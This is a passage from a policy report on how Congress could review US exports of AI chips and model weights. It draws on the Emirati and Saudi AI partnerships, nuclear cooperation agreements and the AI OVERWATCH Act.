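For retransfers to a third country, the law could adopt the Arms Export Control Act's rule that the president may consent only if the United States would make the transfer itself. It should leave out the act's price threshold, since another copy of a model costs almost nothing. The rule also has to cover smaller models that the recipient trains on the original's answers. Otherwise, a government that had promised never to share its American model could sell a distilled version with most of the same hacking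 ability and claim it had kept its promise.

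## Reviewing a large AI partnership as a whole

In a large AI partnership, two governments and several companies agree on chips, data centres, investment and access to models, and carry out the plan over years. They may transfer copies of model weights late in the plan, if at all.

A law that covered only weights would involve Congress after most of a large AI partnership was already in place. Suppose an American developer has spent three years and billions of dollars on a data centre in the Gulf, and then notifies Congress that it wants to install its best model there. Legislators could block the transfer, but doing so would strand much of the investment and break a president's promise to a partner. They would have more freedom if they reviewed the plan before construction began.

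Reviewing each item separately can also obscure the terms of the wider deal. A foreign government might get chips in return for cutting its ties with China, but a committee reviewing one shipment would have little reason to ask whether the government had kept that promise.

### The Emirati partnership

The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced their partnership on 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a new framework between the two governments and a planned 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres, the largest outside the United States. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

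Neither government seems to have published the framework's full text. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) summarises it in four paragraphs. The United States would help launch a first 1-gigawatt data centre that met "robust US security standards", the two governments would ease Emirati investment in America, and a joint working group would start within 30 days. The summary does not mention China, but Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres for Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

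The Emirati side owns the campus. Its builder is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, are due to operate the first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE.

Lennart Heim, then at RAND, estimated that the campus's 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to The National (2025). Press reports in May 2025 described a draft agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. At that rate, filling the campus would take five years.

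The first approvals were much smaller. Microsoft said it had received licences in September 2025 for chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. That November, Commerce authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. Ignoring differences between chip models, it would take about 71 approvals the size of G42's to reach Heim's figure of 2.5 million chips. A committee that reviewed them one at a time might find each reasonable without ever deciding whether the UAE should have the full 2.5 million.

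Commerce then made many of these licences unnecessary. On 10 July 2026 BIS's rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which contains America's most trusted trading partners. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence. So can G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The approval for the two Emirati companies expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and BIS expects them to become American companies by then or apply again. BIS also promised a favourable review of any chip exports involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm.

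BIS expects the change to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, some of which could have covered tens of thousands of chips. Under a law requiring notice of each licence, notices about G42 would have stopped on the day the rule took effect.

### How the UAE protects the technology

Some of the security terms come from companies. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, along with an agreement that sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, G42 is also testing a system that tracks every workload cryptographically in real time and would show American officials who is using its American chips.

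If the system works as described, it would be a better check than most arms buyers accept. But it is still a pilot, and Jacob Helberg, the State Department official responsible for economic affairs, called it "a voluntary framework" while praising it. G42 could presumably withdraw, although it would risk losing its supply of chips.

The war with Iran has added the risk of physical attack. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters reported in September that Emirati officials were considering spreading Stargate UAE's later phases across the country and putting the facilities with the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said only that work on the campus was progressing as planned. A review in May 2025 would have examined one campus in Abu Dhabi. If the sites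 changed this much, approval of a partnership would have to lapse, or the partnership would have to return to Congress.

By late 2026 the partnership had begun but was far from complete. The UAE's ambassador confirmed in May that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived. Reuters reported that 200 megawatts of capacity was due to open in 2026, while the embassy said 500. At Heim's ratio, 200 megawatts would support about 100,000 B200s, or 4% of the planned total.

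### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia launched a state-backed AI company, Humain, the day before Trump visited Riyadh in May 2025. Nvidia agreed to supply it with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000. The two governments signed an AI partnership that November, and Commerce authorised Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent, the same number it authorised for G42.

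Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity, slightly more than the Abu Dhabi campus, and is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to *Gulf Data Centre Projects Press Ahead Despite the Risks of War* (2026), an Arabic-language report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Humain says it is on schedule despite the war. The July 2026 rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so the two Gulf partners now have quite different terms, and a committee that had seen both agreements could have asked why.

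### Whether frontier weights are in the Gulf

No public document appears to confirm that frontier model weights are stored at the Abu Dhabi campus or at Humain's sites, but some are probably already in the UAE. In November 2025 Microsoft said it was using its chips in the country to provide access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. A chip must load a model's weights to run it, so any model Microsoft runs in the UAE must have a copy of its weights there. Microsoft did not specify which models ran locally and which it reached over a network. Any copies in the UAE would still be transfers of weights, but they would be safer than a copy given to G42 because Microsoft would control them.

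The campus will probably hold more. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* promised American cloud companies would use it to offer fast service to nearly half the world's population. To do that with their own models, the companies would have to keep the weights in the UAE. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the first phase will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models.

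A developer could apparently install most models in the UAE without a licence. The July rule dealt with chips, and in November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on weights. The November rule also restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. This supports the UAE's promise about China, but the rule does not require anyone to report a copy of a model.

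### What Congress knew about the partnerships

Congress seems to have learned of the Emirati and Saudi deals when the public did. Four days after the Abu Dhabi announcement, eight Senate Democrats (2025) wrote to the Secretaries of Commerce and State, relying largely on newspaper reports. They feared that the Chinese military could use the Gulf's data centres, and complained that American start-ups were already short of chips. They also called the promised investment in America "illusory".

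Members later raised a possible conflict of interest. Days before Trump's inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoun bought a 49% stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's sons had helped found. The public learned of the purchase only in January 2026. MGX had also used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a reprinted CNBC report, notes that the July rule contains no evidence that these dealings influenced Commerce. House Oversight Democrats wanted an examination of who had initiated, reviewed and approved the chip licences.

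After the July rule, Senator Warren asked Lutnick what analysis Commerce had done. Her letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) cites a Politico report that Commerce staff had warned China might obtain the technology. She also objected that the UAE, unlike every other country in Group A:5, belongs to none of the international groups that coordinate export controls. BIS had justified the change by citing the UAE's help in the war against Iran, the UAE's export controls and an American officer stationed there to monitor trade.

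On 19 August Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks described the rule as among the biggest recent changes in how export law treats any country. BIS had classed it as "not significant" for White House review. In their letter (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026), they asked whether the State, Defense and Energy Departments had agreed to the change, and requested the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or the risk of diversion. Meeks was still asking for those texts 15 months after the framework was announced, so he had probably not received them.

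### The duty to report international agreements

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 may have entitled him to the framework. It requires the executive to send Congress the text of international agreements that are not treaties. Senator Clifford Case and Representative Clement Zablocki wrote it after Congress discovered secret military commitments made during the Vietnam War. The original deadline for sending the text was 60 days after an agreement took effect.

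An amendment passed in December 2022 and in force since September 2023 requires the State Department to report monthly to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees. The department must list the agreements concluded in the previous month, provide the text of those that took effect, and explain the legal authority for each. It must also publish most of the agreements within 120 days.

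The amendment extended the duty to some non-binding documents, because governments often avoid treaty language and sign a "framework" or a "memorandum" instead. The duty covers a non-binding document if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member of either committee asks about it in writing. Documents made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt.

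The May 2025 framework should be covered whether or not it is binding, because it is hard to argue that a plan for the largest AI campus outside the United States has no significant effect on foreign policy. It is unclear whether the State Department reported it. If the department considers the framework insignificant, a short letter from Meeks to Rubio would probably be enough to get it covered. A ranking member's request has to go to the Secretary of State, and Meeks and Kamlager-Dove addressed their letter only to Lutnick.

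The act has two larger gaps. It does not cover contracts between companies, so it would not apply to Microsoft's agreement with G42 or Nvidia's with Humain. And the executive does not have to report an agreement until after concluding it, with no waiting period or congressional vote. Congress could have learned through the act what the president had promised in 2025, but too late to change the promise.

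### How a nuclear cooperation agreement works

Congress reviews partnerships earlier when they involve nuclear power. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, American companies cannot export reactors, their critical parts or fuel to a country until the two governments have a cooperation agreement in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026). The 123 agreement, as officials call it, does not authorise any particular shipment, and companies still need export licences afterwards.

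The law lists nine conditions for the agreement. The partner must accept safeguards (inspections and accounting) on everything it receives, and a country without nuclear weapons must accept international inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities. The partner must also promise to guard the material properly, not to use it for weapons and not to pass it on without American consent. It needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the material, which can both produce fuel for a bomb. If the partner tests a nuclear weapon, the United States can demand everything back.

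The president must keep the foreign affairs committees informed while negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2153*, a summary of the statute. The president then submits the text with an assessment of whether the deal could help to spread nuclear weapons. The committees have 30 days for consultation, and Congress has another 60 days for review. Both periods count only days of "continuous session", which exclude any break of more than three days by either chamber. Officials therefore gain much less by submitting an agreement in August than they would by submitting an arms sale then.

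A nuclear cooperation agreement that meets all nine conditions takes effect after the 90 days unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. The president can exempt an agreement from a condition by finding that the condition would seriously harm American nonproliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's earlier edition of *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*. An exempted agreement cannot take effect until both chambers of Congress pass a joint resolution approving it, which gives negotiators a good reason to obtain every condition.

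### India in 2008 and Saudi Arabia in 2026

The United States used an approval vote for its nuclear cooperation agreement with India, which has nuclear weapons, has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and would not open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let President George W. Bush waive the inspection requirement but required Congress to approve the final agreement. Bush submitted it on 10 September 2008. The House approved it by 298 votes to 117 on 27 September, and the Senate by 86 to 13 on 1 October.

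Congress waived the usual waiting period and finished in three weeks, which suggests that requiring its approval need not cause a long delay when a deal has broad support. The law also barred nuclear exports until India's new inspection agreement was in force. Critics thought that rewarding a country outside the treaty would weaken the treaty. The approval requirement did not stop the deal, but it made each member vote on it.

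Saudi Arabia's agreement shows how a president can avoid such a vote. Ministers signed it in July 2026 and Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). It gives Saudi Arabia a possible path to enriching uranium and leaves out the Additional Protocol, a stricter form of inspection that lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work. But the Protocol is not one of the nine conditions, and Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy found that the text appears to contain everything the law requires. The agreement will therefore take effect unless Congress blocks it.

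Congress had tried to close this gap. A provision of the 2020 defence act requires the president to explain in a report why an agreement lacks the Additional Protocol. Trump sent the report in November 2025. A member who wrote the provision complained in the Congressional Record that the report had gone only to the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee. As a senator, Marco Rubio had written a bill to make the Additional Protocol compulsory for Saudi Arabia. The bill did not pass, and as Secretary of State he recommended an agreement without the protocol.

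The substitute inspections cover only sites where the two countries work together. Inspectors can visit those sites on 24 hours' notice, but they would have no new right to inspect others. Congress also received two confidential side letters.

House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval against the U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal in September (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). The Council on Foreign Relations judged that stopping the deal would take a veto-proof majority. Democrats won both chambers in November, but AGSI, a think tank on the Gulf states, expects the agreement to take effect later in December, before the new members take their seats (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

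The new Congress could still obstruct the partnership. President Reagan submitted a nuclear cooperation agreement with China in 1985, and Congress allowed it to proceed but demanded certifications about China's conduct before any exports. Congress added more conditions after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, and the two countries could not use the agreement until 1998. Congress had those 13 years to change its mind because reactors take so long to plan and build.

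### A framework agreement for AI

Congress could apply the same pattern to AI partnerships. The law would prohibit exporting more than a set number of chips per year, or any weights with a listed dangerous ability, to a country outside the list of close allies until a framework agreement was in force. The chip threshold should be high enough not to affect ordinary business. A threshold of 100,000 B200s, for example, would correspond to about 200 megawatts at Heim's ratio, the size of the first stage of the Abu Dhabi campus.

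The nuclear conditions translate fairly directly, although some would be much harder to check:

| Nuclear condition | Version for AI | Could officials check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on everything supplied | Inspection of every site, with a register of chips and approved models | Yes for chips, poorly for extra copies of weights |
| No use for weapons | No use for cyberattacks on the United States or its allies, or by Chinese military companies | Partly, from customer records |
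| No retransfer without consent | No resale of chips, copying of weights or large rentals of computing to barred companies | Fairly well, except for the weights |
| Adequate physical security | A set security level, tested by outside assessors | Yes |
| Consent for enrichment and reprocessing | Consent for fine-tuning a controlled model or distilling it | Only if the developer runs the machines |
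| Right to demand return | Right to cut off hosted models and chip support | Yes for hosted models, no for a copy already handed over |

An agreement that met all six conditions would take effect after 90 days of session unless Congress passed a law blocking it. Congress would have to vote to approve an agreement that lacked any of them. The Emirati partnership, as publicly described, might well have needed such a vote, because G42's monitoring is voluntary. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025 and would probably have approved it, but members would have read the text first. The administration might also have made the monitoring compulsory to avoid the vote.

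A ninety-day review would not have delayed the campus much. A year passed between the announcement and the UAE's confirmation that the first chips had arrived. A review that began in May 2025 would probably have ended that autumn, about when Commerce authorised chips for G42.

The submission should include all side letters and any linked contracts between companies. It should also disclose investments by the partner's government or ruling family in American AI developers, or in businesses owned by senior officials or their relatives. MGX, for instance, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Such investments may be harmless, but legislators should know about them during the review rather than learn of them later from the press.

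Once a framework was in force, companies could export chips within the agreed quantities without further notice to Congress. This would benefit companies and partners, and might persuade some of them to support the law. Weights should still get their own review, because a framework signed in 2025 could not have described the models of 2027. Otherwise a president could use one vote on data centres to send any future model to those sites.

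### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Its inspectors can detect missing nuclear material by weighing it, sealing containers and comparing the totals with a country's records. Chips can also be counted, since each is a physical object that somebody has to ship and plug in. This method doesn't work for model weights, because someone can take a copy and leave the original in place, so the inventory shows nothing missing.

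It is also harder to check how a data centre is being used. An AI inspector would need to know who is using the chips, because the same chips can help a hospital and a hacking team on the same day, whereas a nuclear inspector does not need to know who uses a reactor's electricity. Checking this would mean examining customer records, and a partner government might refuse to show the United States what its own ministries ask a model to do.

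Buyers can look beyond the United States for reactors as well as for frontier models, though nuclear suppliers are fewer and more coordinated. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates the export policies of 48 governments, but its guidelines are not binding, and Saudi Arabia has sought reactor bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. No similar group exists for frontier models, and Chinese companies publish capable ones for free. The United States may have a stronger position in chips than in reactors, because Nvidia's best products still have few rivals and the UAE gave up Chinese partnerships to get them.

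The largest difference between nuclear and AI agreements is how quickly the technology changes. The Saudi nuclear agreement would last 30 years, and a reactor built under it would do much the same thing throughout, but developers replace frontier models within months. An AI framework should probably expire after about five years, or sooner if the partner moves the sites, changes who controls them or stops the monitoring. Because a data centre needs new chips every few years to stay competitive, renewal would give Congress some influence that it lacks over a finished reactor.

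## The AI OVERWATCH Act: arms-sales review applied to AI chips

No bill before Congress seems to apply arms-sales review to model weights or to whole AI partnerships, but one would apply it to chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before licensing exports of powerful AI chips to China and a few other hostile countries. Its sponsor is Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The bill is the closest thing to a draft law on model weights. Congressional leaders have reportedly agreed to include it in the defence bill for 2027.

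### Why Congress turned to chip licences

For years, both parties agreed that China should not have the best American AI chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a ban on selling China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the export limits, but it reversed the decision a few months later. That December it said it would also allow sales of the far more powerful H200 and of AMD's MI325X, with a 25% tariff going to the Treasury. The Commerce Department issued a rule to this effect in January 2026, capping shipments of each chip at half its American sales. Khawam says the cap would still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce that year.

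Members of Congress had already tried to restrict these sales through the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. The Senate passed it, but negotiators dropped it from the previous year's defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. Mast introduced his bill on 18 December 2025. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), he said the bill would give Congress the same oversight of chip sales to adversaries that it has of arms sales.

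### What the January 2026 version would do

Mast's committee approved a revised version of the bill on 21 January 2026. It covers exports to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, North Korea, Iran and Cuba, and the Secretary of State can add other countries under a US arms embargo. The original *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) also named Venezuela. The bill applies to any buyer whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a listed country, so a Chinese company could not avoid the law by taking delivery in Malaysia.

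The bill directs Commerce to require a licence for these exports. It sorts chips mainly by "total processing performance", a measure Commerce already uses. This is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

The U.S. Senate's later version, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), also has two tiers and states the exact thresholds. A data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more is "covered", as are some weaker chips that have high performance for their size or move data very quickly. A chip scoring 21,000 or more is "restricted". AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, falls just below that threshold, while Nvidia's newer B200, from its Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000.

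Before licensing a covered chip, Commerce must notify the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee and then wait 30 days, or 60 during the summer recess. The Senate version applies the longer period to notices sent between 10 July and 7 September. The notice must include the licence application, the number of chips, the buyer and any conditions on the licence.

In the original bill, Commerce must also certify that it has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to stop the buyer from helping a hostile country's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking. It must certify that Americans will not go short of chips and that the sale will not reduce the US lead in computing power. Commerce must attach its analysis and any alternative assessment by the Director of National Intelligence. This is a clear improvement on the notice about Greece's drones, which gave Congress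 mostly conclusions.

Congress can block the licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. The original bill uses the AECA's procedure for forcing a vote in the Senate, but again has no equivalent for the House. The Constitution gives a president ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. If the president used all ten, both chambers would have to pass the resolution by about day 18 to have any chance of overriding a veto before Commerce could issue the licence.

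Commerce must refuse every licence for a restricted chip, or for any chip first sold after 1 January 2026 that exceeds the lower performance thresholds, so Congress has nothing to review in either case. Nvidia therefore could not get a licence for a new chip by designing it to score 20,999, as it once designed the H20 to fit under an earlier limit.

The bill would cancel existing licences for covered chips. Commerce could not issue new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China. The Senate text sets no deadline for the strategy, but an administration that wanted to sell chips would have good reason to write it quickly. Commerce could not change the thresholds until 24 months after the administration submitted the strategy, a period that Khawam notes would cover most of the rest of Trump's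 term.

The Act would let an American cloud company, such as Microsoft or Amazon, send chips to its own data centres in other countries without some of the usual licences if Commerce designated it a "trusted United States person". The company would have to keep the chips under its ownership and control and meet security standards.

Unlike the AECA, the bill has no emergency waiver. Khawam finds this defensible, since it is hard to imagine an emergency that would require rushing AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

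### From committee to the defence bill

The committee approved the bill 42 to 2, with one member voting present. On 30 April 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version, S. 4456, with two more senators from each party.

Unlike the review clause in Mast's original bill, the one in S. 4456 does not mention a joint resolution or the procedure for forcing a vote, though it still makes Commerce wait 30 days after notifying the committees. A summary by FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, likewise mentions notification but not disapproval. Congress could still pass an ordinary law against a sale, but without the special procedure, Senate leaders could decline to schedule a vote. The 30 days would then give members little more than time to object.

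In late June Mast filed a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act with the House Rules Committee. In mid-July Banks got the bill added to the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It was one of three chip measures aimed at China. The other two were the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking machines. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

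The measures gained support in November after allegations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying for China. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). The administration was less supportive, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying about a week later that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

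On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the three measures to the final defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the bill's supporters needed. Leaders had not released the text by the following day, so it is still uncertain what the law will say about congressional review.

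Faisal reports that the ban on Blackwell-class chips would last at least 18 months and that Congress would have 30 days to block licences for advanced chips outside the ban. The 30-day period suggests that negotiators kept or restored some form of congressional disapproval. It is unclear whether the ban would then expire after its minimum term or Commerce would only gain the power to change the thresholds, as Mast's original bill allowed 18 months after the administration submitted its strategy. The agreed measure also deals with Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres, a gap that the Remote Access Security Act was meant to close.

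If the final text gives Congress 30 days for review but no way to force a vote, the Act will include the AECA's waiting period without the procedure that has produced most of the Senate votes on arms sales. Anyone using the Act as a model for legislation on weights should first check whether it provides a way to force a vote.

### The arguments over selling chips to China

Mast argues that Nvidia wants to sell millions of chips to companies that help the Chinese military. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), he named Alibaba and Tencent. The Defense Department has listed Tencent as a Chinese military company. Supporters also doubt that Commerce's safeguards would work. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that officials would struggle to verify buyers' promises because a company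 can redirect chips once they are in China.

Warren supports all three chip measures. She believes the United States should not send China chips or the equipment to make them, and should tag exported chips to show where they go. Banks accuses Nvidia of spending $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought selling chips was the better way to keep an advantage over China. If Chinese companies run their models on American chips, he argued, the United States keeps some leverage over them. If they cannot buy American chips, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers get the customers and the money to improve. The former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt, who made a related argument about harm to the American chip industry, urged Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) to leave chip controls out of the defence bill.

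China's behaviour gives Sacks's theory mixed support. Its government told companies not to buy H20s and later to pause their H200 orders, while pushing them to buy Chinese chips. It evidently does not intend to depend on American chips for long, whichever ones Washington allows it to buy. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the refusals were a negotiating tactic, because Chinese companies badly need more computing power. If he is right, American chips would help China catch up while it develops its own. A leader of China's chip industry gave a similar reason for importing them.

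Critics also say that the bill takes power from the president. When someone on social media called it an assault on presidential authority, Sacks replied, "Correct." The objection is weak on constitutional grounds, because Congress delegated the power over exports to the president, but it has more force in practice. A president negotiating with Xi Jinping may want to offer chips in return for something else, and 30 days of public argument in Congress could spoil the offer. Many supporters of the bill would see that as a benefit, since they do not think export controls should be traded away in negotiations.

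A few days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act within two days, and two of them made the same typo. Some said the Republican bill would let the House Democratic leader approve chip sales to China. Mast blamed Nvidia, but nobody has established who organised the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. Huang had publicly opposed the bill, though by the December hearing Banks thought Huang had changed sides.

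### Khawam's doubt about the review

Khawam supports congressional review of chip sales but doubts that the bill's version will work well. Like the AECA, the bill leaves out informal review, which he thinks no statute can guarantee. "Legislation can create oversight mechanisms, but it cannot compel good faith," he writes. Without early briefings, members would have to either let through sales they had not had time to study or block them on incomplete information.

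The State Department consults Congress about arms sales partly because the two usually agree that allies should have American weapons and argue only about particular sales. With chips for China, Congress would be using the law to restrain an administration that disagrees with it about the policy as a whole. That administration would have little reason to consult Congress and so give its opponents an extra month to organise.

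This seems right about the first few licences but may be too pessimistic about later ones. Commerce would probably apply repeatedly to supply the same few Chinese companies, and staff who had already studied Tencent would not need to start again. Commerce also wants things from Congress, including a much larger enforcement budget.

Informal review might develop more easily for weights than for chips. Most requests to transfer weights would probably involve allies, and neither party opposes sharing AI with Britain or Japan in principle, so Commerce and the committees could disagree about a particular site or model without fighting over the entire policy. That is a reason to be more hopeful about a weights law, though recent overrides of arms-sales holds show that even a well-established custom can fail.

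Khawam also questions the outright ban on restricted chips. A ban suits the threat Congress sees today, but inertia can keep it in force after that threat changes. He would let Congress review these sales too, with informal holds and no emergency waiver. The executive could then quietly withdraw a proposal once it knew members objected.

### Marking up the bill for weights

Much of the bill's structure would work for weights, but many of its details would not:

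| Clause in the chip bill | Change for weights |
|---|---|
| Commerce must require a licence | Keep, and apply to recipients in every country |
| No general licences | Keep, but let one licence cover a class of models for one recipient |
| Buyers judged by their ultimate parent | Keep, and add copies handed over inside the United States |
| Performance thresholds | Replace with tests for dangerous abilities |
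| Number of chips | Replace with rights to copy, alter and share the weights |
| Enough chips left for Americans | Delete |
| Commerce's analysis and an intelligence assessment | Keep |
| Thresholds fixed for 24 months | Delete |
| 30-day wait and joint resolution | Keep, with a way to force a vote, and require approval for the riskiest transfers |
| Compulsory refusal of the best chips | Keep for hostile countries |
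| Existing licences cancelled | Replace with a register of copies already abroad |
| No licences before a national strategy | Delete |
| Exemption for trusted American companies | Keep for developers' own sites, with a set security level |
| No emergency waiver | Keep for hostile countries, and add a narrow waiver for others |

The licence requirement is the most valuable clause to copy because it is in the statute. Commerce stopped enforcing its 2025 control on weights with an announcement, and in July 2026 it removed many chip licences for the UAE by changing a rule. It could do neither under a statute providing that it "shall require a license". The ban on general licences would stop Commerce from approving all exports to a country at once and sending Congress a single notice, or none. A weights law would need the exception in the table so that an ally could receive several versions of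 a model after one review.

The AI OVERWATCH Act covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Chips handed to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Ohio still have to pass through customs to reach China, but model weights do not. A weights law should therefore extend the rule about parent companies slightly, so that handing weights to such a subsidiary counts as a transfer.

The performance thresholds work because a chip's speed is a stable physical property. Two engineers who test an H200 will get nearly the same result, and the chip's performance will not rise to that of a B200 after delivery. Test results for a model are much less stable, so Commerce would need skilled testers as well as licensing officers to apply similar thresholds to models.

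Fixing the thresholds for two years would be a serious mistake. At its 2025 pace, Anthropic would release about eight versions of Claude Opus in that time. The freeze would also prevent Commerce from tightening the thresholds when it discovers a new danger. The chip bill's other safeguards on changes, a vote by several agencies and 30 days' consultation with Congress, would be useful if they applied only when Commerce wanted to loosen the thresholds.

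Chips are exported in batches, so if Commerce licenses 10,000 H200s and the buyer misuses them, Congress can block the next 10,000. A buyer that misuses model weights already has the complete set, which leaves Congress no later shipment to block. The bill's certification about domestic supply also makes no sense for weights, because sending a copy abroad does not reduce the supply in the United States.

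The promise of "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" is harder to adapt because hidden copies are so hard to rule out. An official could honestly certify such mechanisms only if the weights stayed on machines under American control. That rule would be sensible for anyone linked to a hostile military but too strict for a British ministry. For the ministry, Commerce could instead certify the security of the site and list the people allowed to use the model.

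Cancelling licences would achieve little for model weights. Cancelling a chip licence stops any shipment that has not left, but the weights would already have arrived, and most developers probably have no licence to cancel. Congress should instead give developers perhaps 60 days to report every copy of a covered model already abroad, including where it is and who controls it. There seems to be no public list of these copies.

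The government should still have to refuse transfers to hostile countries, because a disapproval vote would be a poor defence against giving China's army a copy it could keep. Khawam's worry about inertia is easier to address for weights than for chips. If the ban covers only models with a dangerous ability that the best published model lacks, it ends for each model once someone publishes a model that matches it.

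### What a list of hostile countries would miss

The chip bill can cover only hostile countries because Nvidia wants to sell to China. American developers are much less likely to ask permission to send their best weights to China or Russia. A weights law covering the same countries might produce no notices, and members of Congress might take this to mean that no copies were going abroad.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are not on the list, so the chip bill would not have required notice of the reported 2025 plan to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year. The bill's exemption for trusted companies would even make some exports to the Gulf easier. Under Mast's original bill, owners based in countries of concern may hold no more than 10% of a trusted company, but an Emirati owner would not count towards that limit. If G42 became an American company, as BIS expects, it could perhaps apply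 for trusted status while Abu Dhabi still controlled it.

Friendly countries are also where an adversary would look for a copy of the weights to steal. The chip bill covers re-exports to China from any country, and the Chip Security Act would help officials detect them. Huang acknowledged at the December hearing that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, so even large hardware is hard to track. A stolen copy of a model would be even harder to track, so Congress has to ask about security when the weights first go to the friendly country.

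Covering every country would make a bill harder to pass. The short list of adversaries helped Mast win 42 votes in a committee that often divides by party over arms sales, and it let him promise cloud companies faster exports to other countries. Those companies would worry about a bill that also covered allies such as Britain and Japan, and so would the allies. Sponsors could reassure them by keeping the capability test demanding, so that ordinary commercial AI models would need no notice for any destination, and by applying the shorter review to transfers to secure sites in close allies.

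## Testing a sample law on five transfers

American companies already place closed models in other countries, usually on machines they run themselves. For example, OpenAI lets some customers choose to have their requests handled in Europe (*Introducing data residency in Europe*), which implies that it keeps copies of its models there.

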